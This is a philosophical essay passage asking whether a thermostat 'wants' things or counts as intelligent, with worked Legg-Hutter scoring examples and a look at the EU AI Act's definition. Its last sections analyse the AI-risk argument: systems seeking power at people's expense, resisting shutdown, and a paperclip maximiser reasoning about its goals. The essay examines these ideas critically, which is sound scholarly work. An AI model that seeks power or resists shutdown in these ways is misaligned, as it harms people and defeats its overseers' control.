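In Carnap's example, scientists replaced the everyday concept "warmer", which depends on how things feel to us, with temperature. The two concepts are similar, since when one thing feels warmer than another, it usually has a higher temperature. A thermometer gives precise rules for applying the new concept. Temperature also appears in simple laws, such as the one that relates it to the pressure and volume of a gas. Each criterion is a matter of degree, and Carnap was willing to give up some similarity for other benefits. For example, he accepted the biologists' decision to stop counting whales as fish because it was useful in their research.

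Want₁ does fairly well as a scientific concept. It is simple, we can make it reasonably precise, and it is fruitful, since the theory of feedback applies to torpedoes, thermostats and a patient's shaking hand. But it isn't very similar to ordinary wanting, because it includes the tank of a flush toilet and leaves out Nora's wish that she had never been born. A scientist who finds the concept useful could just as well call it "regulation", which wouldn't imply that a toilet has hopes.

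P. F. Strawson, the father of Galen Strawson, objected that replacing a concept doesn't solve a philosophical problem about it but only changes the subject. Pinder reconstructs the objection with a plate that feels warm to Jessica and cold to Luke. Neither seems mistaken, and the plate can't be both warm and cold, so it seems to follow that it is neither. If we talk only about temperature, the puzzle disappears, because a thermometer can show that one of them is wrong. But we still don't know what was wrong with the original reasoning, or why it seemed convincing.

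Carnap replied to Strawson that ordinary language is like a pocketknife, useful for many things but too crude for some. Nobody would accuse a bacteriologist who cuts very thin slices with a microtome of avoiding the problem of how to use a pocketknife. Patrick Maher pointed out that the bacteriologist had no problem about pocketknives to solve, whereas the person Strawson had in mind does want to understand the ordinary concept. An engineer can ask whether the pipes will freeze without using the word "want", but the word is essential to the question of why it seems both natural and absurd to say that a thermostat wants a warm room.

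Pinder observes that Strawson's charge of changing the subject applies only if we stop using the old concept. If we keep both, we can compare them. Regulating the temperature is only one of the usual signs of wanting a warm room, which may be why the word "want" seems both right and wrong for a thermostat. Strawson would say that the comparison explains this and that the new concept is only an aid. Pinder thinks a new concept can do more, because we may be able to prove something about it and then argue that the same is probably true of the old one.

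That kind of argument is only as good as the similarity between the concepts. MacDermott and colleagues proved that no system gets a positive score on their measure for a goal it can't affect. Applied to wanting, this result would imply that the Weather Watchers, who can't affect the weather, can't want sun. Most people would say they can, so the measure differs from the ordinary concept in this respect.

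### What people say about shapes and machines

We can partly test how close a definition is to ordinary use by asking people. Jonah Schupbach tested a formula for how well a hypothesis explains some evidence this way. He showed people balls drawn from one of two urns and asked how well each urn would explain the results. According to Pinder, the formula came closer to their answers on average than its rivals did. Psychologists have also studied when people describe things in terms of wants and intentions, and people do so very readily.

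Heider and Simmel (1944), in *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, showed undergraduate women a silent film of about two and a half minutes. A large triangle, a small triangle and a disc, cut from cardboard, move around a rectangle with a flap that opens like a door. Heider and Simmel asked the first group, of 34 women, to write down what happened. Only one described the film almost entirely in geometrical terms, and even she called the large triangle "he" at one point. The others described the shapes as living things, mostly people and in two cases birds. Nineteen told a connected story. In one, two men fight over a girl, who "apparently does not want to be with the first man".

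Heider and Simmel told a second group, of 36, to treat the shapes as people, and 35 of them described the large triangle as aggressive, bad-tempered or something similar. They showed a third group, of 44, the film in reverse. All but two again saw human actions, but their stories varied much more. So the descriptions depended on how the shapes moved as well as on the viewers' readiness to see people.

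These women probably didn't believe that a piece of cardboard had desires. One of them joked about lovers in a two-dimensional world. Heider and Simmel used words like "fight" and "chase" in their own description of the film, explaining that a purely geometrical description would have been too complicated to follow. Dennett would expect such language from anyone taking the intentional stance. But we can't tell from the experiment whether the viewers were using "want" literally, in a weak sense or only to tell a story.

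The same uncertainty affects research on how people talk about AI. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) classifies "The model wants" as volition and "The model feels" as emotion. It also puts desires under volition but preferences under emotion, and it allows the categories to overlap. Someone who says a chatbot wants to help might therefore be describing what it does, how she thinks it feels, or both.

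In a survey cited in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 67% of 300 US residents attributed some level of consciousness to ChatGPT after an interaction. This suggests many people mean more than a description of its behaviour, although "some level" covers a wide range of opinions.

Such opinions are also easy to change. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, made three short videos based on Dennett's three stances, one presenting language models as machines, one as tools and one as companions. In November 2024 they randomly assigned 470 US adults with no special knowledge of AI to watch one of the videos or none. The participants then rated how far language models have each of 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions, remembering things and feeling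 tired. Those who watched the companion video gave higher ratings than the other groups. The machine and tool videos didn't change these ratings, though they affected things like trust.

Chen and colleagues found the same pattern nine months later with 604 people. In that study, people who had watched the machine video were also less likely to rely on answers that contradicted themselves. The difference in ratings gives some support to the idea that how we describe machines has practical effects. It can't be evidence about what the models are like, because the models were the same whichever video people watched.

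Chalmers's ban lasts only until we find out what two people disagree about, so it doesn't follow that we should stop using mental words for machines altogether. Causal Map's *The car won't start* (2026) imagines a conversation in which one speaker tries to avoid them. He objects to "won't" because it implies that the car had a choice, and to "hates the cold" because nobody in the situation hates anything. After measuring the battery, he begins to say what the car wants, stops himself, and says that the voltage is below what the starter "needs". Everyone understands such phrases when talking about a car, and the piece argues that using them doesn't commit us to thinking that cars have feelings.

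Studies of usage could show whether Clara or Hugh uses "want" as most English speakers do. They could also show how similar a proposed definition is to the ordinary concept, and help us notice distinctions worth keeping, since a distinction that mattered to people for centuries has often entered their language. They could provide some indirect evidence about what is valuable, if our values are a guide to that and we can find out which kind of wanting we care about. But if a survey found that nine in ten people were happy to say that a thermostat wants the room warm, Hugh might start talking as they do and still expect the thermostat to do nothing when the gas runs out.

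## Does a thermostat count as intelligent under the definitions used in AI safety?

People disagree about what "intelligent" means, much as they do about "want". AI researchers have often defined intelligence as a quantity, so they can ask how intelligent a thermostat is without first deciding whether it counts as intelligent.

### Achieving goals in many environments

*Universal Intelligence* (2007), by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, starts from psychologists' definitions of intelligence. Most of these describe an individual who succeeds at something by learning to deal with surroundings that nobody could fully know in advance. Legg and Hutter concluded that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". McCarthy similarly called intelligence the computational part of the ability to achieve goals, and thought that people, many animals and some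 machines have it to different degrees.

Legg and Hutter turned their definition into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Υ (upsilon) is the intelligence score, and the sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate. The other terms are:

- π, the agent's policy, which says what it does after any history of observations and rewards
- V(π, μ), the total reward that the agent can expect in the environment μ, on a scale from 0 to 1
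- K(μ), the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ
- 2^(−K(μ)), the weight of μ, which halves with every extra bit

The reward is a number that measures how good the agent's situation is, and it takes the place of a goal. In chess, the agent might receive 1 for a win and 0 otherwise.

Simple environments get more weight because Legg and Hutter thought an intelligent agent should prefer simple explanations, a principle known as Occam's razor. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 in an intelligence test should answer 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 gives the same four numbers and continues with 58. The weights favour agents that expect simple patterns. They also make the exact score impossible to compute, since no program can work out K in every case. Legg and Hutter therefore suggested estimating the score by testing an agent on a sample of environments.

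Legg and Joel Veness wrote in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) that the measure covers everything from the simplest reactive agents to the best possible agent. A thermostat is about as simple as a reactive agent can be. The rock's policy is simpler still, because it does nothing whatever happens. The rock still scores above zero, because some environments give the maximum reward regardless of what the agent does.

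To score a thermostat, we choose the goals, most of which have nothing to do with temperature, and measure how well its fixed responses happen to serve them. The score doesn't depend on what the thermostat wants or how it works inside. Legg and Hutter accepted that an enormous table of ready-made answers would be intelligent if it did well in enough environments, and thought that understanding and consciousness mattered only if they affected performance. Rosenblueth and Wiener had also judged purpose by behaviour alone, but Legg and Hutter's definition is harder to satisfy by accident because it covers what an agent would do in situations it has never encountered.

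### A rock, a thermostat and a learner

Three environments show how the formula works. In the first, the agent controls a heater and a cooling system, and earns reward by keeping a room between 70°F and 74°F. The second is the same except that the wires are swapped, so switching on the heat makes the room colder. In the third, the agent earns reward for leaving everything switched off.

The learner is a small program that starts with no idea what its switches do. It tries them and repeats whatever earns reward, which costs it a tenth of the possible reward in each environment. With some invented but plausible scores for the others, we get this:

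| Environment | Weight | Rock | Thermostat | Learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room with correct wiring | 1/2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Room with swapped wires | 1/4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Reward for switching nothing on | 1/8 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

The totals are

rock: 1/2 × 0.2 + 1/4 × 0.2 + 1/8 × 1 = 0.275

thermostat: 1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 0.2 + 1/8 × 0.2 = 0.575

learner: (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8) × 0.9 = 0.7875

(The weights add up to 7/8. The last eighth belongs to all the environments we have ignored.)

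Most people would put the three in this order, but it depends on the weights. Here are the totals for the same scores with two other sets of weights:

| Weights | Rock | Thermostat | Learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 | 0.275 | 0.575 | 0.7875 |
| 1/4, 1/8, 1/2 | 0.575 | 0.375 | 0.7875 |
| 0.01, 0.01, 0.98 | 0.984 | 0.208 | 0.9 |

The rock scores higher than the thermostat whenever the third environment has more weight than the first, because their scores differ only in those two environments, and by the same amount. But either one can outscore the learner only if a single environment has more than seven-eighths of the total weight.

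Legg and Hutter discussed the chess computer Deep Blue, a specialist that would score very low on their measure because it can only play chess, which takes a fairly long program to describe. They ranked it below a simple program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward. A room with a heater takes a shorter program to describe than chess does, so the thermostat may well outrank Deep Blue. But the thermostat is also a specialist, in a simpler task, and has no more general ability than Deep Blue. Legg and Hutter therefore could not easily defend that ranking by saying that they measure general ability and not how impressive a system is.

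### Who chooses the weights?

The weights depend on K, and K depends on the reference machine, Legg and Hutter's term for what is in effect a programming language. In one language, the shortest programs for the three environments are one, two and three bits long, which gives the first set of weights. In another, they might be two, three and one bits long, which gives the second set. No single program could have a weight of 0.98, but a common variant of the definition adds up the weights of all the programs that produce an environment, and that total can be as close to 1 as we like.

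Any such language can imitate any other using a translation program, so changing languages never changes K by more than the length of that program. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) explains that a predictor based on a badly chosen language therefore makes only a limited number of extra mistakes, however long it runs. But even a small change in K can reverse the order of two intelligence scores. The rock overtook the thermostat when no program's length changed by more than two bits, and translating between real programming languages takes far more than that.

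Leike and Hutter proved that the problem in the toy case is general. For any policy that a computer could follow, such as doing nothing, there is a reference machine on which no other policy scores more than a tiny amount higher. For the policy of doing nothing, this machine puts nearly all the weight on an environment that behaves normally until the agent acts, and then never gives a reward again. Even the cleverest agent can therefore score only slightly higher than the rock.

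Leike and Hutter also showed that a capable agent can get a very low score. AIXI is a theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score if it and the measure use the same reference machine. But suppose the measure uses a different machine, which puts nearly all the weight on an environment where AIXI's first move leads to permanent zero reward and any other first move leads to permanent maximum reward. AIXI then scores close to zero. For agents with a fixed lifetime, another choice of machine makes every policy equally intelligent. Its programs begin with random bits that scramble the agent's actions, as if someone tossed a coin before each use of the thermostat to decide whether to swap its wires. Leike and Hutter concluded that the measure is "entirely subjective".

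Leike and Hutter accepted that these machines are unnatural. For example, any program for the one that makes every policy equal must be at least as long as the agent's lifetime in steps. Legg and Hutter had admitted in 2007 that changing the machine could change the ranking, but expected this to matter little if people kept to simple machines. However, it is hard to say which machines are natural. According to Leike and Hutter, Markus Müller tried to find out by giving more weight to machines that others can imitate with short programs, but his method doesn't produce a stable set of weights. We could require a short translation to and from some standard machine, but we would still have to choose that machine.

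Another suggestion is to make the weights symmetric, so that an agent acting at random scores exactly 1/2. One way is to pair every environment with a twin that has the same weight and gives a reward of 1 − r wherever the original gives r. The rock behaves the same way in both, so its two scores add up to 1 and it averages 1/2. The thermostat also averages 1/2, since it responds to temperature but not to reward. The rock and the thermostat therefore tie, however we divide the weight among the pairs, while the learner still gets 0.9 in all six environments.

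Symmetry keeps the rock from scoring above 1/2, but someone could still choose environments in which the learner scores below 1/2. For example, one environment could reward the agent's first action and then give nothing ever again if the agent repeats it. In its twin, the first action earns nothing, but repeating it earns the maximum reward from then on. An agent that repeats actions that earned a reward and drops those that didn't will do badly in both, while the rock does badly in one and well in the other. If we put enough weight on this pair, the rock again scores higher than the learner.

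With a graded measure, nobody has to decide whether a thermostat is intelligent, and a score slightly above zero does no harm. But instead of choosing where to draw the line, we now have to choose how to weight the environments, which matters most for simple systems. Whether a thermostat ranks above a rock depends almost entirely on what we reward, whereas a system that does nearly as well as the specialists in every environment will come out ahead under any but very lopsided weights.

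Simplicity may also be the wrong basis for the weights. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports relating intelligence to good decisions in many environments, but rejects using Occam's razor to weight them. A hospital takes a longer program to describe than a pair of buttons, but that doesn't make being able to run a hospital less important than being able to alternate between two buttons.

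### Hitting a small target

In a 2008 blog post, *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky proposed measuring how small a target a system hits. We rank the possible outcomes by how much the system prefers them, then find the fraction that are at least as good as the one that happened. The system's optimization power, in bits, is

log₂ (1 / fraction)

Suppose that without a thermostat the room would be equally likely to end up at any temperature in a 64-degree range. The thermostat keeps it within a 4-degree band, which is 1/16 of the range, so its optimization power is log₂ 16 = 4 bits. Its optimization power would be 6 bits if it kept the room within a 1-degree band, and 0 bits if it allowed the whole range.

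The answer depends on what we think would have happened without the thermostat. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a 2023 post that compares several such measures, represents this with a "default distribution" over outcomes. On a mild day when the room would have stayed between 70°F and 74°F anyway, the thermostat has no optimization power. If the room could never have reached 70°F without it, the same thermostat has infinitely many bits of optimization power, because the fraction of default outcomes in that range is zero.

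The rock can score fairly high on this measure. We can divide a hillside into 64 patches of equal size and assume that the rock prefers lower patches but would otherwise be equally likely to end up on any of them. If it reaches the lowest patch, it has 6 bits of optimization power, more than the thermostat. If we assume instead that it would roll downhill anyway, it has none. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* asked whether the principle of least action, a law of physics that determines the path a moving object takes, would count as infinitely intelligent.

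Yudkowsky had already argued that we should treat something as an optimizer only if supposing that it has preferences lets us describe events more briefly, and no better description leaves preferences out. If a coin always comes up heads, we can just say that, without mentioning preferences. He thought the idea of optimization was most useful when we can't predict a system's intermediate steps but can still predict a narrow final outcome. Another commenter observed that this is true of a program that finds the best way through a maze, but not always of a stone rolling down a hill. It is hardly true of a thermostat either, since anyone who has seen its strip can predict every step.

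Even for real optimizers, more bits of optimization power don't always mean more intelligence. One commenter imagined an AI whose only goal is that a certain coin not come up heads on its next toss. It vaporizes the coin and then uses the energy of a star to check that it succeeded, yet its optimization power is at most about one bit. Another pointed out that a village idiot who learns the password to an enormous bank account can bring about far more than Einstein can. A thermostat's bits also accumulate over time. If each hour's temperature were independent of the last, keeping the room in range for a day would add up to 96 bits.

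Yudkowsky defined intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization" rather than as optimization power alone, so his definition also considers how many resources a system uses and how many kinds of problem it can solve. A thermostat uses few resources but works in only one domain, unless we count winter and summer as separate domains. To compare two systems that work in several domains, we have to decide what counts as a domain and how important each one is, which is much like choosing weights for environments.

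In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares describe intelligence as predicting the world and steering it. A weather forecast predicts without steering. An ordinary thermostat steers, at least in the sense that the room ends up warm, but it predicts nothing, and a rock does neither. The engineer, not the thermostat, made the prediction behind the little wire that shuts the furnace off early. If intelligence requires both predicting and steering, the ordinary thermostat doesn't qualify, but a thermostat with a clock that estimates how early to start the furnace does, because it does a little of each. That seems about right, as long as people remember how little the definition requires.

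### Learning new skills efficiently

Other definitions are meant to exclude systems that are good at only one thing. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it started with and how much experience it has had. He argued against judging intelligence by skill, because a designer can give a system almost any amount of skill by building in knowledge or supplying enough practice. By his definition, if two thermostats both learn to have a room warm by six o'clock, one after a week and the other after three years, the first is more intelligent. A standard thermostat has no intelligence in this sense, because an engineer built in its ability to keep the room in range and it never learns anything else.

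The idea is older than AI. Legg and Hutter quote the psychologist Herbert Woodrow's definition of intelligence as "the capacity to acquire capacity", and note that under this definition it is hard to say whether a child is less intelligent than an adult, since the child knows less but learns quickly. They attribute the ability to solve a hard problem immediately to experience, which partly matches Chollet's view. But they object to definitions that count a system as more intelligent for using less computing power. If a rat had human abilities, they write, we wouldn't call it more intelligent than a human just because its brain is smaller.

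Chollet's definition seems wrong for a system that has finished learning. A doctor with forty years of experience might still reason brilliantly about her patients after a brain injury that left her unable to learn new procedures. By his definition, she would be very skilled but have hardly any intelligence. Chollet could accept that, and the disagreement might then be only about how to use the word "intelligence", but anyone who wants to know what a system can do now will also need to measure its skill.

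Chollet also created a set of puzzles, ARC, to test how well a system handles tasks it hasn't seen before. In the original version, each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In December 2024 ARC Prize, which runs a contest based on the puzzles, announced that OpenAI's model o3 had scored 75.7% within a set cost limit, and 87.5% with about 170 times as much computing.

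After that, nobody could cite low scores on the original puzzles as evidence that AI systems can't handle unfamiliar tasks. But an ARC score isn't quite the quantity Chollet defined, because calculating that also requires knowing how much relevant practice the model had in training. For example, OpenAI had trained o3 on some of ARC's public puzzles, so the model had at least seen tasks of the same kind.

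### Matching a well-educated adult

Yudkowsky complained in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* that psychologists' and dictionaries' definitions are "black boxes containing human parts". Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately used humans as the standard in *A Definition of AGI* (2025). They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of "a well-educated adult". *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) describes it as surprising that AI researchers had argued about general intelligence for so long with little reference to the psychologists who measure it in people.

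The definition uses the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which arranges human abilities in a hierarchy, with dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom, broad ones such as reasoning, knowledge, memory and processing speed above them, and general intelligence at the top. Hendrycks and colleagues give an AI tests adapted from those used on people and combine the results into a score from 0% to 100%, where 100% means AGI. The rock, the thermostat and our learner presumably all score 0%, although the learner can adapt to three environments and the other two can't. The score therefore doesn't distinguish among simple systems. This is acceptable in a definition of AGI but would be a fault in a definition of intelligence, since a rat would score no higher.

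The definition may exclude too many advanced systems. Hendrycks and colleagues scored GPT-4 and GPT-5, both of which OpenAI has since replaced with stronger models. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) describes the results in studies of that period as "jagged", with great knowledge alongside serious weaknesses, above all in storing long-term memories. A system with that weakness would score below 100% even if it did better research than any human. The paper also notes that the definition leaves open whether an AI must be able to act on its own or need only perform well when prompted.

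How far one weakness should lower the score depends on how we combine the results. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) compares models under different values of an exponent p. The usual formula for an average of this kind is

((x₁^p + x₂^p + ... + xₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

where x₁ to xₙ are the scores for each ability. Say that one system scores 60% on both reasoning and memory, and another scores 100% on reasoning and 20% on memory. When p is 1, this is the ordinary average, and both systems get 60%. When p is −1, the even system still gets 60% but the uneven one gets 33%. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* points out that in people an extreme weakness in one ability usually causes serious problems overall, which is a reason to choose a low p. It is a weaker reason for machines, because someone can give a machine with no memory a notebook or a database.

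The tests may also classify the wrong things as intelligent. People who are good at one kind of mental task tend to be good at others, so a few tests reveal a lot about a person. Legg and Hutter warned in 2007 that this needn't hold for machines. A collection of separate programs for completing number sequences, matching shapes and solving verbal analogies might get a respectable IQ score but be almost useless for anything else.

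### What the law counts as an AI system

Regulators need more than a score, because a law either applies to a product or doesn't. Article 3(1) of the European Union's AI Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that is designed to work with some autonomy and has explicit or implicit objectives. It "infers" from its input how to produce outputs, such as forecasts, text, advice or decisions, that can influence physical or virtual surroundings. The system may adapt after deployment but doesn't have to.

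A digital thermostat, whose chip compares the temperature with two stored numbers, meets most of this definition. It runs unattended, has an explicit objective and affects its physical surroundings. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) adds that we may deduce implicit objectives from a system's behaviour, and by that standard almost everything has an objective. The older thermostat probably fails the first condition, because the Commission says that AI systems must be "computationally driven", and few people would call the bending of a metal strip computation.

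The digital thermostat does not meet the Act's definition because it does not infer. Recital 12, part of the Act's introductory text, says that the definition should not cover systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". A person chose the thermostat's two numbers and wrote the rule for using them. Dretske gave a similar reason for denying that the thermostat has beliefs: the engineer, not the device's own experience, connected the strip to the furnace. The legal test is broader than his, however, because it covers both machine learning and systems that reason from facts and rules supplied by human experts.

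That leaves simple systems that do learn. The Commission excludes four kinds of system, even though some of them can infer in a narrow sense:

- systems that speed up or improve established methods of mathematical optimization
- basic data processing, such as sorting a database or filling in a spreadsheet
- classical heuristics, or rules of thumb, such as a chess program that searches ahead and scores positions by fixed rules
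- simple predictions that a basic statistical rule could make just as well, such as forecasting tomorrow's temperature from last week's average

The thermostat that learns when to start the furnace would probably fall under the last of these, because its estimate is only a running average of past results.

These exclusions are harder to defend than the recital. The chess example sounds a lot like Deep Blue, which most people would call AI if they call anything AI, and the Commission elsewhere lists search among the techniques that can make something an AI system. The Commission also excludes logistic regression, a standard method for learning to predict yes-or-no outcomes from data. It says that long-established use may indicate that a system does only basic data processing. The same method could then count as AI when it is new and stop counting once it is familiar. The guidelines aren't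 binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the definition means. The Commission says it will update the guidelines as new cases arise.

Including a few clever thermostats in the definition may make little practical difference. According to the Commission, the vast majority of AI systems will face no requirements under the Act, because its obligations depend mainly on what people use a system for and how much harm it could do. A program that screens job applicants can be subject to strict rules, but the maker of a thermostat that learns when a family gets up will usually have no obligations under the Act, whether or not the thermostat is an AI system.

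## Does the case for AI risk depend on a permissive sense of "want"?

Misclassifying a clever thermostat under the AI Act would do little harm. The meanings of "intelligent" and "want" matter more in the argument that very capable AI systems would pursue goals at people's expense. If that argument works only with the weak sense of "want" that applies to thermostats, it proves much less than its supporters think.

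This version of the argument combines those discussed by Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, and by Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*. Italics mark the words in question.

1. Developers will probably build AI systems much more *intelligent* than people.
2. Systems that *intelligent* will *want* things, and will find ways round whatever stops them from getting those things.
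3. Almost any level of *intelligence* can go with almost any final *goal*, so being *intelligent* won't by itself make a system *want* what is good for people.
4. Developers don't know how to make sure that a system has the *goals* they intend.
5. Power and resources help with almost any *goal*, so a system that *wants* something will seek them, even at people's expense.
6. People couldn't stop a system much more *intelligent* than they are.

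The conclusion is that some such system will probably take what people need, and may leave them with no control over their future. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "orthogonality thesis" for the claim that any level of intelligence can go with any goal.

| Claim | Sense it needs | Does a thermostat qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| People couldn't stop a more intelligent system | "intelligent": better than people at nearly every mental task, including planning and persuasion | no |
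| Intelligent systems will want things | "want": choosing actions by what they are expected to bring about, and trying others if they fail | no |
| Any intelligence can go with any goal | "intelligence": skill at reaching an outcome; "goal": the outcome used to choose between plans | it has a narrow skill but no plans |
| A system that wants something will seek power | "want": caring about the outcome enough, and about people little enough, to take things from them | no |

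None of these claims is about want₁, the permissive sense in which a thermostat wants the room at 70°F. Thermostats want things in this sense but don't try to acquire resources, so it would be a mistake to agree that AI systems want things because even thermostats do, and then conclude that AI systems will seek power.

We can also state the case for AI risk without the word "want". Thorstad takes his version from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who claims that by 2070 it will be possible to build powerful "agentic" systems and that there will be strong incentives to do so. Carlsmith also claims that it will be much harder to build aligned systems, meaning roughly ones that do what their designers intend, than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use. He argues that some of the misaligned systems will seek power over people, that this power-seeking will grow until humanity has lost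 all power, and that this will be a catastrophe. Even without the words "agentic" and "seek", people would still disagree about whether AI systems will one day take control of computers, money and factories against their owners' wishes, so the dispute isn't merely verbal by Chalmers's test.

### Leaving feeling out

None of the six premises mentions feeling. A program that breaks into a hospital's computers does the same damage whether or not it enjoys doing so. The argument therefore doesn't depend on whether machines can be conscious. Even if the pleasure theory of desire is right, and an AI system that feels nothing has no desires, the argument's supporters can say that the system steers toward outcomes instead of saying that it "wants" them.

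People who argue that AI is dangerous without claiming that it has feelings can't rely on motives that depend on feeling in people, such as greed or the fear of death. If they say that an AI system would resist being switched off, they need another reason. Müller and Cannon quote one from the computer scientist Stuart Russell: a robot "can't fetch the coffee if it's dead". This reason depends on the robot being able to work out that it couldn't fetch the coffee if it were switched off. A thermostat can't work out the effects of being switched off, and it doesn't resist.

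### From thermostats to beavers

Yudkowsky and Soares mostly avoid saying that simple things want anything. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they call behaviour "wantlike" if it robustly steers toward a particular destination. They say that rocks don't behave this way, because rocks get stuck, but that thermostats do a little.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect behaviour to become more wantlike as systems learn, predict and plan, and a thermostat does none of these. A spider might have 50,000 neurons for everything it does, so it probably builds its web by following fairly fixed instructions. A beaver has a far larger brain. If the first twigs it collects are rotten and break, it can probably learn to expect the same of similar twigs and fetch different ones. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they are speculating about beavers, but they also give the example of a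 driver. Someone who has memorised "sharp left at the gas station" knows one route, while someone who has learned the street map can plan routes she has never driven.

As evidence that even a little planning is useful, they point out that brains use a lot of energy. They argue that a mouse's brain would have stayed as small as a spider's if it were no more flexible.

Part of this is true by definition. If "wantlike" means steering reliably toward an outcome, then systems that steer more reliably are more wantlike. The substantive claim is that predicting, planning and learning are the best way to succeed at many different tasks, so developers who select for success will get systems that want₂ things, meaning they are disposed to do whatever they believe would bring those things about. The examples of the mouse and the driver make this plausible, but they don't show which outcomes the systems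 will want.

The thermostat is at the bottom of the scale, and giving it a larger furnace and a more sensitive strip wouldn't move it up. It would hold the temperature more steadily but be no closer to making a plan. Someone who refuses to call the thermostat's behaviour even slightly wantlike can still accept everything Yudkowsky and Soares say about the beaver.

### Two kinds of intelligence

Müller and Cannon think the case for AI risk equivocates on "intelligent". They reduce it to two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and the second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. To escape human control, a system would need general intelligence, the kind people have, but more of it. But the second premise is true of instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding means to a given goal. If "intelligent"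 changes meaning between the premises, the argument is invalid.

They then try using one sense of "intelligence" throughout. If it means general intelligence, they think the orthogonality thesis becomes doubtful, because people can think about their goals and give some up. Someone brought up to care only about counting grains of sand could come to doubt that it was worth doing, and a system that surpassed people at nearly everything should be able to do the same.

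Müller and Cannon doubt that a system with only instrumental intelligence would be dangerous. Chess programs already play far better than people and threaten nobody, because they consider only moves on the board. To become a threat, such a program would have to take into account facts outside the game, for example that it can't win if someone turns it off. Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out his orders, with a general, who may see that it is better to lose a battle in order to win the war. They argue that a system able to take the general's view should also be able to consider whether winning matters. If a Go program could work out that killing everyone would improve its chances of winning, they see no good reason why it would be unable to consider that some things are more important than Go.

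In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He agrees that a superintelligent Go program could consider any thought a person can, but it could do so without accepting the thought. For example, a more intelligent system would be less likely to accept that the moon is made of green cheese. If the program uses "better" to mean "leading to more wins", it will also reject the claim that keeping a promise is better than breaking it when both lead to the same number of wins.

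Häggström also explains why a system might reconsider its final goal and still keep it. Suppose an AI system whose goal is to maximize the number of paperclips considers whether to care about ecosystems instead. Its only standard for comparing the two goals is the number of paperclips each would produce, and it will usually get more by keeping its current goal. He describes an exception, in which a more powerful AI system threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the first one changes its goal, and offers a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if it does. The first system then agrees to care about ecosystems, because that gets it the most paperclips.

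This shows that a system could fully understand ethics without being moved by it. Thorstad complains that arguments for AI risk often describe a "wise fool", wise enough to overpower humanity but too foolish to respond to the reasons against doing so. Häggström's system isn't foolish, though, since it understands those reasons but isn't moved by them.

Häggström's reply is less convincing about whether real systems would be like that. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why the paperclip maximiser couldn't come to see that ecosystems matter more. Häggström answered that its goal would then have been to make paperclips until something worthier came along, not to maximise them. By that standard nothing could give up its final goal on reflection, because we would revise our description of the goal afterwards, as we did with the rock that stopped against a tree. Häggström admits that his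 answer involves "a bit of circularity". He also accepts that his argument would fail if there were an objective morality that any sufficiently intelligent system would discover and feel bound to follow, although he doubts that there is.

People usually revise a goal because of something else they care about. A man might give up a promotion, for example, because he wants to see his children. A system with only one goal has nothing to weigh against it, but a system with several might change its mind as people do. Whether it would change for the better depends on what else it wants, which its intelligence doesn't determine. Müller and Cannon therefore haven't shown that the argument needs two senses of "intelligent", because general intelligence may include the ability to reflect on goals without guaranteeing a particular result.

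The orthogonality thesis has another ambiguity. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* distinguishes the claim that high intelligence can go with almost any motivation from the claim that it is about equally likely to go with any motivation. Häggström's paperclip maximiser supports only the first claim. It gives us a reason not to assume that intelligent systems will be kind, but it doesn't show how likely they are to be dangerous, which depends on how developers build them.

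### Coherence and the twitching robot

Some people have tried to show from the nature of rational preferences that any sufficiently intelligent system must have goals. Suppose a woman prefers bananas to cherries, apples to bananas and cherries to apples, and will pay a cent for each swap to a fruit she prefers. If she starts with a cherry, a trader can swap it for a banana, the banana for an apple and the apple for a cherry. She ends up with a cherry again and three cents less.

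John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences meet a few conditions chooses as if maximising the average value of some utility function. One condition is that the preferences don't go in circles, as they do when someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Others can exploit a person with circular preferences by charging a little for each trade around the circle. A superintelligent system presumably wouldn't let people exploit it this way, so it would look to us like a maximiser, and many people think a powerful maximiser would be dangerous.

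The AI researcher Rohin Shah rejects that last step in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018). He uses the construction that made the rock a perfect maximiser. Any policy is optimal for a utility function that rewards following it, so a robot that only twitches is a maximiser in this sense, and so is a program that always chooses the action whose name starts with "A". Nobody can exploit them with trades, yet neither seems to want anything. Even the woman with the fruit may be a maximiser if her preferences are about whole histories, because she may like histories in which she swaps fruit in a circle.

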